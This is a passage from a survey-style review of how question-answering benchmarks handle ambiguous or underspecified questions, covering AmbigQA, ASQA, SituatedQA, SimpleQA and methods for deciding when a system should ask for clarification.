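If measures of a model's uncertainty could separate ambiguity in the question from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), a benchmark's users could estimate how much of a system's error came from the questions. Many of these measures are based on how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Suppose a model gives one answer in six out of ten attempts and another answer in four. If the question has two readings, and 60% of askers mean the one that fits the first answer while 40% mean the one that fits the second, the model's distribution is exactly right and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the question has only one reading and the second answer is correct, all of the uncertainty is epistemic, at −log₂ 0.4, or about 1.3 bits. The model's answers are the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues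 prove that no calculation based only on a model's answer distribution can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Their experiments fit the proof. They tested how often a measure gave the higher score to whichever of two questions had more epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. On TriviaQA, which they treated as having one answer per question, the measures scored between 0.65 and 0.91, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 on the AmbigQA questions. The models had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the true distributions came from the Wikipedia counts, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

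Underspecified questions may cause less trouble here than questions that simply have many answers. *MAQA* (2024) found that measures lost much less accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions that called for several answers, and attributed the difference to most AmbigQA questions asking for a single answer. A model that adopts the default reading will vary its answers mainly when it doesn't know the fact. Tomov and colleagues' scores also suggest this, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 on a dataset of questions that have many answers however they are worded.

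Nahum and colleagues try to avoid the problem by ignoring the answers. They have a model write out possible readings of a question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Answers can make a question look less or more ambiguous than it is, because a model that knows only one film's release date may give that date whichever film is meant, and a model that is unsure may answer two rewordings of one reading differently. Their estimates were much less correlated with epistemic uncertainty than those of methods that use answers, but not much better at detecting ambiguity. Averaged over three benchmarks, their method ranked an ambiguous input above an unambiguous one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers.

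*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* tested six measures for predicting wrong answers and found that they worked better on unambiguous questions. Combining all six did not fix this. For "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", the answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on variation among answers gave a 73.8% chance of error, although the model's answer was acceptable. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity reduced the predicted chance to almost zero.

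The average improvement was smaller. With all six measures combined, Qwen3-14B's score for ranking its AmbigQA answers by reliability rose from 0.555 to 0.571, on a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. Giving the predictor AmbigQA's own labels raised the score only to 0.575.

The same experiments show that some error on underspecified questions is avoidable. The researchers accepted an answer to any listed reading, which should remove the penalty for choosing the wrong reading and make ambiguous questions easier. But Qwen3-14B answered 49.7% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 54.8% of the unambiguous ones, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.2% and 63.1%. These small models often did not know the answer to any of the readings.

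## Can a benchmark score these questions fairly without asking the user?

A benchmark's accuracy ceiling depends partly on which answers it accepts, so its builders can raise the ceiling without changing the systems they test. They can store an answer for every reading of a question, write the missing constraint into the question, keep only questions with one answer, or tell the judge what the asker wanted. Any of these can make the score fairer, but each slightly changes what the score measures.

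### Storing every answer

In AmbigQA, a system sees only the original question and has to return every plausible answer. Min and colleagues score the whole set. If a system returns *m* answers, the benchmark stores *n*, and *k* of the system's answers match stored ones, then

precision = k / m, recall = k / n, F1 = 2k / (m + n).

*Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022) uses the example "Who directed Scarface?" Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 one. Oliver Stone wrote the 1983 film but directed neither.

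| System's answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| De Palma, Hawks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| De Palma, Hawks, Stone | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| De Palma, Stone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Exact match against a single stored answer would score De Palma 1 and Hawks 0, or the reverse. Answer-set F1 gives a score of 0.67 to either name alone, which is fairer if people mean the two films equally often. It's less fair if nearly everyone means the 1983 film, because a system that names only Hawks still gets 0.67.

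A system can also sometimes raise its expected score by guessing. Suppose it is sure of De Palma, knows there is a second answer, and thinks that answer is Hawks with probability p. Adding Hawks gives an expected F1 of 0.5 + 0.5p, which is higher than the 0.67 for De Palma alone whenever p is above one third. On a question with only one stored answer, adding an unnecessary second answer lowers the score from 1 to 0.67.

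A system that knew every fact but always gave a single answer could no longer reach 100%. With the shares of AmbigNQ test questions that have one, two, three, and four or more answers (counting the last group as four), its average would be about

0.44 + 0.24 × 2/3 + 0.16 × 1/2 + 0.16 × 2/5 ≈ 0.74.

The best system in 2020 scored far below that, with 35.9% on all test questions and 26.0% on those with several answers. It mostly failed by leaving answers out. On development questions with several answers, its precision was 49.6% and its recall 25.3%.

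A list of names doesn't show which film each person directed, so AmbigQA also requires a rewritten question for each answer. Min and colleagues score each rewrite by comparing the words the system added or removed with those an annotator added or removed. For "Who made the play the crucible?", the annotator replaced "made" with "wrote". A system that adds "in 2012" instead gets zero for the rewrite, even though the two rewrites share most of their words. The best system scored only 6.3% on this measure. The measure can be too strict, since one pair of rewrites about the founding of New York got 0.67 although Min and colleagues considered both correct.

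The method needs a complete list of answers, and people often miss some, but it is not especially expensive. Min and colleagues paid $0.75 per question to a worker who looked for answers and $0.15 to one who checked them, or roughly $14,000 for the whole dataset.

### One long answer for all the readings

In *ASQA* (2022), Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues argue that even a list of answers with rewritten questions can leave the asker confused. For example, two people ruled France in 1830, and someone who asks who the ruler was probably also needs to know that there was a revolution that year. For *ASQA*, trained annotators wrote a paragraph, averaging 65 words, for each of 6,316 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, explaining why there are several answers and how they relate. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023), which tested later systems on the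 same data, reports an average of 3.4 different short answers per question.

The simplest ASQA score is the share of stored short answers that appear word for word in a system's paragraph, so a bad paragraph can easily score well. Asked who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, one system wrote that Rick Kriseman won in 2016 and Rick Baker in 2017. There was no election in 2016, and Kriseman won in 2017. The stored answers are Kriseman for 2017, Kriseman for 2013 and Bill Foster for 2009, so the paragraph would get two thirds of the credit for containing Kriseman's name.

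A second score, Disambig-F1, is harder to fool. A separate question answering model reads the paragraph and tries to answer each fully specified question from it, such as "Who won the 2017 mayor race?". The score is the average token F1 of its answers. Stelmakh and colleagues combine this with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the annotators' paragraphs that discourages padding:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L).

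Disambig-F1 correlated at 0.99 with human judgments of how many readings an answer covered. That figure comes from 45 questions and only six sources of answers, including a very weak system and annotators who had seen the answer list, so a high correlation was easy to get.

| Source of the paragraph | Stored answers included | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system without the answer list | 41.0% | 26.4 | 33.7 |
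| People who searched for themselves | 51.8% | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| System given the answer list and sources | 88.7% | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| People given the answer list | 98.4% | 77.4 | 61.8 |

The 2022 systems are long out of date, but the second row still matters. People who got only the question and a search tool included about half of the stored answers. Differences in wording don't explain this, because human judges who read their paragraphs also found only 52.7% of the readings covered. Their lack of special training for the task may explain some of the gap. Even so, a system with a very high ASQA score would find readings that a reasonably careful person misses, and some askers would not want a paragraph about every reading.

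### Putting the date or place in the question

If the missing constraint is a date or a place, a benchmark can supply it. For SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi had crowd workers write a short timeline for each question whose answer changes over time, giving the current answer, the previous one and the dates of the change. Questions that depend on location were scarce, so the researchers made some by deleting place names from NQ-open questions. One of these, "When was the last time states were created?", has the answer 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. A system receives the question with one date or place, and its response must exactly match the answer for that date or place.

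Zhang and Choi's simplest method was to add a phrase such as "as of 2017" or "in Nigeria" to the question. Adding the place raised accuracy from 6.1% to 25.0% for a system that searched Wikipedia. Without it, the system was correct 23.8% of the time when the place being tested was the United States, but only 2.9% of the time when it was a rarely mentioned place. Many of the system's errors about other countries occurred because it interpreted the question as being about a default place, not because it couldn't answer for the right one.

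Adding a date to the question, by contrast, lowered overall accuracy from 19.4% to 18.6%. On questions whose answer never changes, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, apparently because the extra phrase interfered with the system's answers. Further training on dated questions raised overall accuracy to 23.0%.

Zhang and Choi also asked undated questions as if it were February 2021 and compared the questions whose answers had changed since 2018 with the rest.

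| System | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Searches Wikipedia from December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| Searches Wikipedia from February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| Searches Wikipedia from February 2021, with newer training data | 28.1% | 17.2% |

With the updated Wikipedia, the system was still about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had not. The samples are small (267 and 209 questions), so the 95% interval for that gap is about 8 to 22 points. The questions in the two groups also differ, and the changed ones may be harder for other reasons. But newer training data closed part of the gap, which suggests the system was partly repeating answers it had learned from older data.

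Zhang and Choi also report that, for rarely asked locations, the score of a system that answered from memory fell from 21.5% to 11.7% after further training. The score of the system that searched Wikipedia fell less, from 27.9% to 25.0%. A system that can look up a place evidently depends less on having seen it in training.

Even when a question states its date or place, exact match can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently. Zhang and Choi answered 100 questions with dates and 100 with places themselves, and scored 57% and 34% respectively. They attribute the low scores to remaining ambiguity and to mismatches such as "July 5, 1945" against "5 July 1945". More than half of the location questions have answers that involve a date or time, so exact match is a particularly poor choice for them.

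### Benchmarks of facts that change

Other benchmarks write the date into the question from the start. For *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2021) took facts with start and end dates from Wikidata, a public database, and generated questions such as "Which team did Lebron James play for in 2007?". Changing the year can change the answer, so a system cannot do well by always giving the most famous team. Systems received the relevant Wikipedia page, which makes the task easier than open-domain question answering. The best system in 2021 scored 46% on the harder version, compared with 87% for people.

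More recent benchmarks of factual recall in models have kept the explicit dates. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions chosen to reflect what many users are interested in, but a fact qualifies only if it is static or the question states the time, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?". The stored answers then stay correct for years. However, people seldom write questions this way. Chen and colleagues found a time phrase in fewer than 5% of Natural Questions.

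The alternative is to leave the question undated and keep updating the answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cites similar benchmarks, such as RealTime QA, which test whether a system can use search tools to find fresh information. Updating the answers preserves the question's natural wording and its usual default reading, "now". But somebody has to maintain the answers, and scores from different months are hard to compare because the questions may have become easier or harder. It also doesn't help when the asker meant an earlier year.

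### Asking only questions with one answer

The most widely used short-answer benchmarks of recent years avoid the problem. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that paid trainers wrote to have a "single, indisputable answer". Trainers had to ask "which city" or "which company" Barack and Michelle Obama met in, because "where" could be answered with Chicago or with a law firm. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A question about a television character's partner had to name the season, but trainers could not add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought that would make the dataset contrived.

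A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the answers differed. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, 2.8% turned out to have real faults, including ambiguity. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether to drive or fly. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian exhibition, which happened in both 2014 and 2015.

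Haas and colleagues at Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities) and later cut 101 of the 1,218 questions then remaining, or 8.3%, because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. That is well above the 2.8% OpenAI found, but the earlier steps had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are more likely to get a faulty question wrong.

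Their records show how much a cleaner answer key can change a model's score, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check for conflicting sources | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct ambiguous and conflicting non-numeric items | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Remove items with conflicting numbers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
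| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the questions that all leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The model gained 4.4 points before Haas and colleagues made the set harder again. Missing constraints account for only part of this gain, since 1.9 points came from accepting approximate numbers. Still, faults in a benchmark can lower a system's score by a few points even when the questions were written to have one answer.

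Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly in 2024. By February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects published scores, listed ERNIE 5.0 at 74.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3%. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind (2025) reports 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since been released and probably score higher. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, still includes the benchmark among its tests.

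All of these scores measure models' memory. Haas and colleagues note that performance on SimpleQA Verified is nearly perfect when models can use search tools. Models that can search therefore almost always find the answer to a clear question if it has been published, so SimpleQA Verified is of little use for evaluating them. A growing share of their errors on everyday questions should come from other causes, including choosing the wrong interpretation of the question.

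SimpleQA's grading rules would not suit underspecified questions. The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that asks which Obama the user means counts as not attempted. The SimpleQA Verified rules also count a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. This is reasonable when the question names Barack Obama. But for "Who directed Scarface?", the same rules would give no credit to a reply that names both directors, even though AmbigQA and ASQA reward that reply most.

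Epoch AI went a step further in August 2026, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, when it began telling models that there is no penalty for being wrong and that they should give their "single best guess". Previously, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made their scores hard to compare as measures of knowledge. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new instruction makes sense for measuring memory, but it also tells a model not to raise any doubt about what the question means.

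### Should a test keep the ambiguity?

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger want builders of question answering benchmarks to rule out unintended answers the way quiz writers do. The person who knows the most should win a quiz, but an ambiguous question can give the win to someone who happened to make the same assumption as the writer. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that rejects a correct answer about the women's hockey team is badly edited, and its scores depend partly on luck.

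Min and colleagues, by contrast, regard ambiguity as inherent in questions people ask to find information, because someone exploring a new subject often can't know which details would make a question clear. If benchmark builders remove every ambiguous question, they test systems on easier questions than the ones users ask.

The SimpleQA questions give this argument some support. One asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in 2017-18, which is clear, but few people would type it. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified include a question about the episode in which Derek and Meredith "get legally married" in *Grey's Anatomy*, while the person who typed a similar question into Google left out "legally".

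The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger object mainly to hidden ambiguity, and AmbigQA makes ambiguity explicit. Boyd-Graber was also among the organisers of the EfficientQA competition, who argued against avoiding questions that require assumptions about the asker.

Quiz standards seem better for comparing what systems know. The EfficientQA rankings barely changed when the organisers removed ambiguous questions, so leaving them out loses little information about which system knows more. But a score on clear questions can't predict how often people will get the answer they wanted. To predict that, a benchmark needs questions as people ask them and some record of what they meant.

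### Telling the judge what the asker wanted

Malaviya and colleagues leave the query unchanged and give the missing context to whoever judges the response. They sampled 3,580 queries from five chatbot benchmarks and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro decide which ones needed more context. All three agreed that 1,881 did. For each of these, a model wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, one question was about the budget, with the answers "Economy", "Mid-range" and "Luxury". GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent imaginary user.

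The average query received 9.3 follow-up questions. When 251 people checked a sample covering 154 queries, majorities rated about 76% of the questions as important. They rated about 90% of the answer sets as realistic and about 75% of them as complete. The contexts are therefore plausible, although nobody checked whether they match the people who wrote the queries.

Judges then compared responses from pairs of models under three conditions: no one saw the context, only the judges saw it, or the judges saw it and the models also received it before responding. Three people judged each of 100 queries per pair, and five language models judged the full set.

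Agreement here means the average share of judges who chose the most popular verdict. Among human judges, agreement was 66–71% without context, 71–75% when only the judges had the context, and 74–76% when the models being judged had it too. Among language model judges, agreement rose from 64–73% without context to 75–81% when only the judges had it.

These figures make agreement look stronger than it was. If three people chose between two responses by tossing coins, all three would agree a quarter of the time and two of three would agree otherwise, for an average of 75%. With five people, the average would be about 69%. Allowing ties lowers both chance figures somewhat, but human agreement was still close to chance in every condition, and only one of the six increases in human agreement was statistically significant. Agreement among the language model judges rose clearly, from about chance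 to well above it.

The context may not be the only reason for the increase among human judges. Those who saw the context had to mark whether each response met each requirement before giving an overall verdict. Judges without context had no such checklist, and a checklist alone might make people more consistent.

Context also changed which model won. Each cell below shows the percentages of comparisons that the first and second models won. The rest were ties.

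| Models | Judges | No context | Judges have it | Judges and models have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40.2, 48.8 | 40.9, 50.5 | 52.8, 33.0 |
| | Language models | 39.1, 53.0 | 53.7, 46.0 | 68.1, 31.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 58.8, 37.5 | 45.9, 36.5 | 55.6, 24.4 |
| | Language models | 47.4, 47.1 | 44.9, 54.6 | 75.3, 24.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 38.8, 54.1 | 36.7, 50.0 | 49.4, 34.5 |
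| | Language models | 55.2, 39.2 | 46.7, 52.9 | 63.9, 35.9 |

When only the judges saw the context, the language-model judges reversed their preference in all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost tied. The human judges reversed their preference in two pairs, but only after the models being compared had also seen the context and written new responses. Those two reversals show that some models follow stated preferences better than others, which is a different ability from guessing what an unexplained query means. The human results also rest on fewer than 100 comparisons each. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the percentages imply that wins changed from 33 and 40 to 48 and 30, respectively.

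The models are from 2024, so the rankings are out of date. The method also needs some adaptation for factual questions, because about 76% of the sampled queries were open-ended requests and fewer than 2% were ambiguous in the narrow sense. A judge who knows that the asker means the 1932 *Scarface* still has to know who directed it. AmbigNQ could supply the correct answer, because its annotators stored a fully specified question with each answer. The benchmark would then show the system the original question and the judge one of the specified versions.

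### What each remedy stops measuring

| Remedy | What a high score shows | What the score no longer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Store every answer | The system can find the listed readings and their answers | Whether it knows which reading is most likely |
| State the date or place | It can answer for a particular time or place, including unusual ones | Whether it notices that the detail is missing |
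| Ask only clear questions | It knows the fact, or can find it | How it handles any missing constraint |
| Give the judge the context | Its response suits one described asker | How well it serves everyone else who types the same words |

A benchmark could combine the first and last remedies by weighting each reading r of a question q by P(r | q), the share of askers who mean it. A response's score would be the sum of the shares for the readings it answers. If 90% of the people who ask about *Scarface* mean the 1983 film and the rest mean the 1932 one, "De Palma" would score 0.9, "Hawks" would score 0.1, and a short reply that gives both with their years would score 1. A small penalty for length would stop systems from listing every film with a similar title. Nobody has measured these shares for NQ-open or AmbigNQ, and doing so would mean asking people what they meant soon after they typed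 the question.

Even this score would count the reply "Do you mean the 1932 film or the 1983 one?" as a failure, because it doesn't name a director. AmbigQA and ASQA would give it no credit, and SimpleQA's grader would mark it as not attempted. Malaviya and colleagues' comparisons include an imaginary user's answers to about nine follow-up questions, but a model that asks a follow-up question receives no reply.

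## How can a system tell when to ask for clarification?

A system that asks a clarifying question can beat the accuracy ceiling for single answers, because the reply tells it which reading the user wants. But every question interrupts the user, and some users can't give a useful reply. A system should therefore ask only when the expected improvement is larger than the cost:

value of asking = (expected best accuracy after the reply) − (best accuracy now) − (cost of the interruption).

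The penalty for asking a clarifying question has to be in the same units as accuracy. If a user would accept a 5-percentage-point lower chance of a correct answer to avoid the question, the penalty is 0.05.

Suppose 60% of askers mean one reading of a question, 40% mean another, and the system knows both answers. It is right 60% of the time if it answers at once and every time if the user says which reading they want, so asking gains 0.40 before costs. Now suppose 60% of users can't answer the clarifying question, and that they split between the readings like everyone else. For them the system has to fall back on the more common reading. Its expected accuracy is

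0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76,

and the gain falls to 0.16.

| Share of askers who mean each reading | Best accuracy now | Gain if every user can reply | Gain if 60% cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A question with a strong default reading is rarely worth clarifying. The table also assumes that the system must commit to one answer. If a short reply that covers both readings would satisfy everyone, the best accuracy without asking is already 1, and asking only delays the answer.

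The rule comes from decision theory, where the expected value of perfect information is the most a person should pay to learn something before choosing. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied it to clarifying questions on technical help forums. They define the value of asking question q about a post p as

EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) U(p + a),

where the sum runs over the possible replies a, and U measures how complete the post would be with that reply added. In their example, someone needs help with a setting in Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer would help. Asking about the make of their wifi card would bring an easy but useless reply. Asking whether they have one exact version of the system's core software would probably bring a "no" or "I do not know".

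Rao and Daumé trained their model on about 62,000 forum posts and had it rank ten candidate questions for each of 500 test posts. Its top choice matched at least one of two experts' picks for the best question in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but not the ranking formula, and 17.5% for random choice. The models no longer differed significantly once the researchers removed the question that a forum member had actually asked. The formula can't determine whether to ask a question at all, because it leaves out the value of answering immediately and the burden of interrupting, which are the same for every candidate question.

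### Judging the question by its wording

To apply the full rule, a system would need the probability of each reading. Most methods estimate something simpler, such as whether the question is ambiguous.

The method that takes the least work is to classify the question's text. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the question, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label. (In AmbigNQ's development and test sets, 51% to 56% of questions have several answers. This is lower than 60%, perhaps because those shares count the shortest accepted list.) The classifier could hardly have done much better, because many ambiguities show only in the evidence.

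The same system then tried to rewrite the questions it had classified as ambiguous, and it introduced false distinctions. The question "Where was snow white and the huntsman filmed?" is about a 2012 film, but one rewrite was about filming in 2017 and another was about the first season of a TV series.

Larger models have the same difficulty. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten language models to label 1,000 AmbigQA questions as ambiguous or clear. The dataset classes 575 of them as ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but did noticeably worse on the clear ones, because they labelled too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and was right on about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones, so its average across the two types was little better than chance. The newest models tested were from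 the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later models have surpassed.

### Reading the evidence before deciding

A system can also search first and ask only if it finds conflicting answers. The Harry Potter question doesn't seem ambiguous until the system finds a passage that mentions both the premiere and the general release.

In 2020, Min and colleagues compared two systems that searched Wikipedia first with one that classified and rewrote the question before searching. One search-first system kept every answer that scored above a threshold, and the other read the best passages and wrote a list of answers. Their answer-set F1 scores on the test questions were 32.3% and 33.5%, compared with 24.8% for the system that rewrote the question first. All three scores are low by current standards, but the gap supports looking at the evidence first.

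Conflicting answers can also come from an outdated page, an extraction error, or a question that has many answers. If every retrieved passage is about the default reading, the system finds no conflict even when the question is underspecified.

Giving a language model retrieved passages is not enough for it to recognise ambiguous questions. When Su and Cardie added retrieved Wikipedia text, the models got no better at this, and some got worse. They improved mainly on clear questions. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated a relevant passage as evidence that the question was answerable, without checking whether other readings remained. A system that relies on retrieval probably needs a separate step that extracts the answers and compares them.

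### Sampling several answers

Another approach, which needs no documents, is to have the system answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how far the answers agree. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole and colleagues drew ten answers per question from PaLM. Their repetition score is the share of those ten that match the answer the model gives without randomness. Their diversity score is 1 − d/10, where d is the number of distinct answers. Both scores measure confidence, so a lower score means more disagreement.

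*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. If a model's usual answer is Johansson, and it answers Johansson in six of ten samples and Holloway in the other four, repetition is 0.6 and the diversity score is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

Repetition worked well for deciding which answers to trust. On AmbigQA, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 82.1% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the probability PaLM assigned to its answer. A system that had to be 80% accurate could answer 26.2% of the questions with repetition and 17.4% with probability. On clear questions from Natural Questions, the two measures ranked answers about equally well, at 83.0% and 84.3%.

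The same samples were nearly useless for finding ambiguous questions. Cole and colleagues tried several methods, including counting disagreements and asking the model directly. The best classified 58% of questions correctly, while labeling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time. Tomov and colleagues proved that varied answers can't show whether the question is ambiguous or the model doesn't know the fact. A clarifying question helps only when the question is ambiguous.

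### Sampling what the user might mean

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tried to keep the model's lack of knowledge from affecting the uncertainty score by sampling user intentions instead of answers. The model first writes a clarifying question, then ten replies that a user might give. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy over these groups, and the system asks its question when the score is high.

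For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question is whether the user means awards won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated replies are "awards won" and 20% are "nominations", the entropy is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The model can produce these replies even if it can't answer either version of the question.

Their test is close to the decision rule. The researchers let each method choose a fixed share of the questions to clarify, then measured how much it gained as a percentage of the gain from clarifying every question. Clarifying a random 10% of the questions would achieve 10% of that gain. On AmbigQA with GPT-3, sampling intentions achieved 17% when it could clarify 10% of the questions, and 49% when it could clarify 30%. An older method that calculates entropy over groups of sampled answers achieved the same percentages.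 With two Llama 2 models, sampling intentions was slightly better at finding questions that would benefit from clarification on the larger model and slightly worse on the smaller one. These results, from 2022 and 2023 models, give little reason to sample intentions rather than answers for factual questions.

The experiment also shows that the benefit of asking depends on how often the model's default reading is the intended one. When every reading of an ambiguous question counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. When Zhang and Choi took the intended reading from the original Natural Questions annotations, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The gain fell from 18 points to 10 because GPT-3 was already guessing the more common readings. Both gains assume a user who can always reply, since GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions and the replies using the full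 list of readings.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) combines the two kinds of sampling. A model writes several clarified versions of the question and answers each one, and disagreement between the answers counts as a sign of ambiguity. However, if all the clarified versions fit one reading, the answers won't reveal the ambiguity.

### When a model always settles on one reading

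All these sampling methods depend on the model's output varying when a question is ambiguous. Suppose a model always interprets *The Jungle Book* as the 2016 film. It answers "Scarlett Johansson" ten times out of ten, so its repetition score is 1, the same as for a clear question that it reliably answers correctly. If its simulated users all mean the 2016 film too, the entropy over intentions is zero. But a clear question about an obscure fact produces ten different guesses. A system that asks for clarification whenever its sampled answers differ would then ask about the clear question but not the ambiguous one.

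*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, the most capable of which was GPT-4.1, using 539 sets of related questions. Each set includes a clear question and a version with a necessary detail removed, such as "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?" Annotators checked that no reading of the incomplete version was clearly more likely than the others.

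Every measure did worse, on average, when incomplete questions were added to the clear ones. The score for entropy over groups of answers fell from 0.589 to 0.444, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The models seemed less uncertain about incomplete questions than about clear questions they got wrong. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline in a smaller test. The instructions may have contributed by requiring a one-sentence reply with "only the answer", which pushes a model to commit to an answer.

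Choosing one reading of a question is less harmful when most users share that reading. But in *Why Don't You Know?*, the annotators had removed any default reading, so most users would have had no reason to share the readings the models chose.

### Counting the readings a model can answer

A system need not wait for alternative answers to appear by chance. Tang and colleagues ask the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that would have that answer. It then answers the specific question several times, and the procedure keeps the answer only if it reliably comes back. "Sterling Holloway" stays on the list, for example, if the model keeps giving that name when asked about the 1967 film. The system then follows a simple rule:

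- If no answer remains, it declines to answer.
- If one answer remains, it gives that answer.
- If two or more remain, it asks what the user means.

The count depends on the model as well as the question, and Tang and colleagues argue that it should. If a model knows only the 2016 cast, it can't answer even after learning that the user means the 1967 film. This fits the value-of-asking formula, in which a reply has value only if it leads to a better answer. The drawback is that a user who meant the 1967 film still gets "Scarlett Johansson", with no warning that there was another film. A model with a search tool could ask and then look up the older cast, so the argument is stronger for models that answer from memory.

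Tang and colleagues tested four models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Their count was the best method overall for detecting whether a model could answer more than one reading of a question. Most of the earlier methods, including Zhang and Choi's, performed close to random guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the earlier methods were designed to detect ambiguity in the question itself.

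The extra checking helps stronger models less. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.5 achieved an answer-set F1 of 49.3% with the full procedure and 46.9% when asked just once to list the plausible answers. Putting the three-part rule in the prompt without making the model list anything brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify when necessary.

The rule also ignores how likely each reading is, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A system following it asks about a question with a 95/5 split between readings as readily as one with a 50/50 split, although clarification could gain at most 0.05 on the first and 0.50 on the second.

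### Asking too rarely and asking needlessly

Models that can recognise an ambiguous question still usually don't ask for clarification. Su and Cardie also gave their ten models the same questions to answer, without mentioning ambiguity. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than around 5% of the ambiguous questions. Answer rates were typically above 95%, and adding retrieved passages made clarifying questions even rarer. *Why Don't You Know?* also found clarification rates near zero, though this is unsurprising given its instruction to give only the answer.

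An older result from Cole and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they showed PaLM examples in which the answer was "Unknown", it declined to answer 27% of the clear questions but only 5% of the AmbigQA questions, even though the AmbigQA questions were harder. The prompts for the two sets differed, so the comparison is rough.

In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether better prompting helps models detect ambiguous queries. Their benchmark has about 12,000 queries, a little over half of them clear. The ambiguous ones fall into eight categories, four of which cover missing details about people, times, places and other things. For example, "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" needs a year. Asking models to reason step by step or showing them worked examples improved detection only slightly and could make the smaller models overconfident. Even when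 a model correctly flagged a query as ambiguous, it often had trouble identifying which ambiguity to ask about. The strongest model tested was the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, so the results are a historical baseline.

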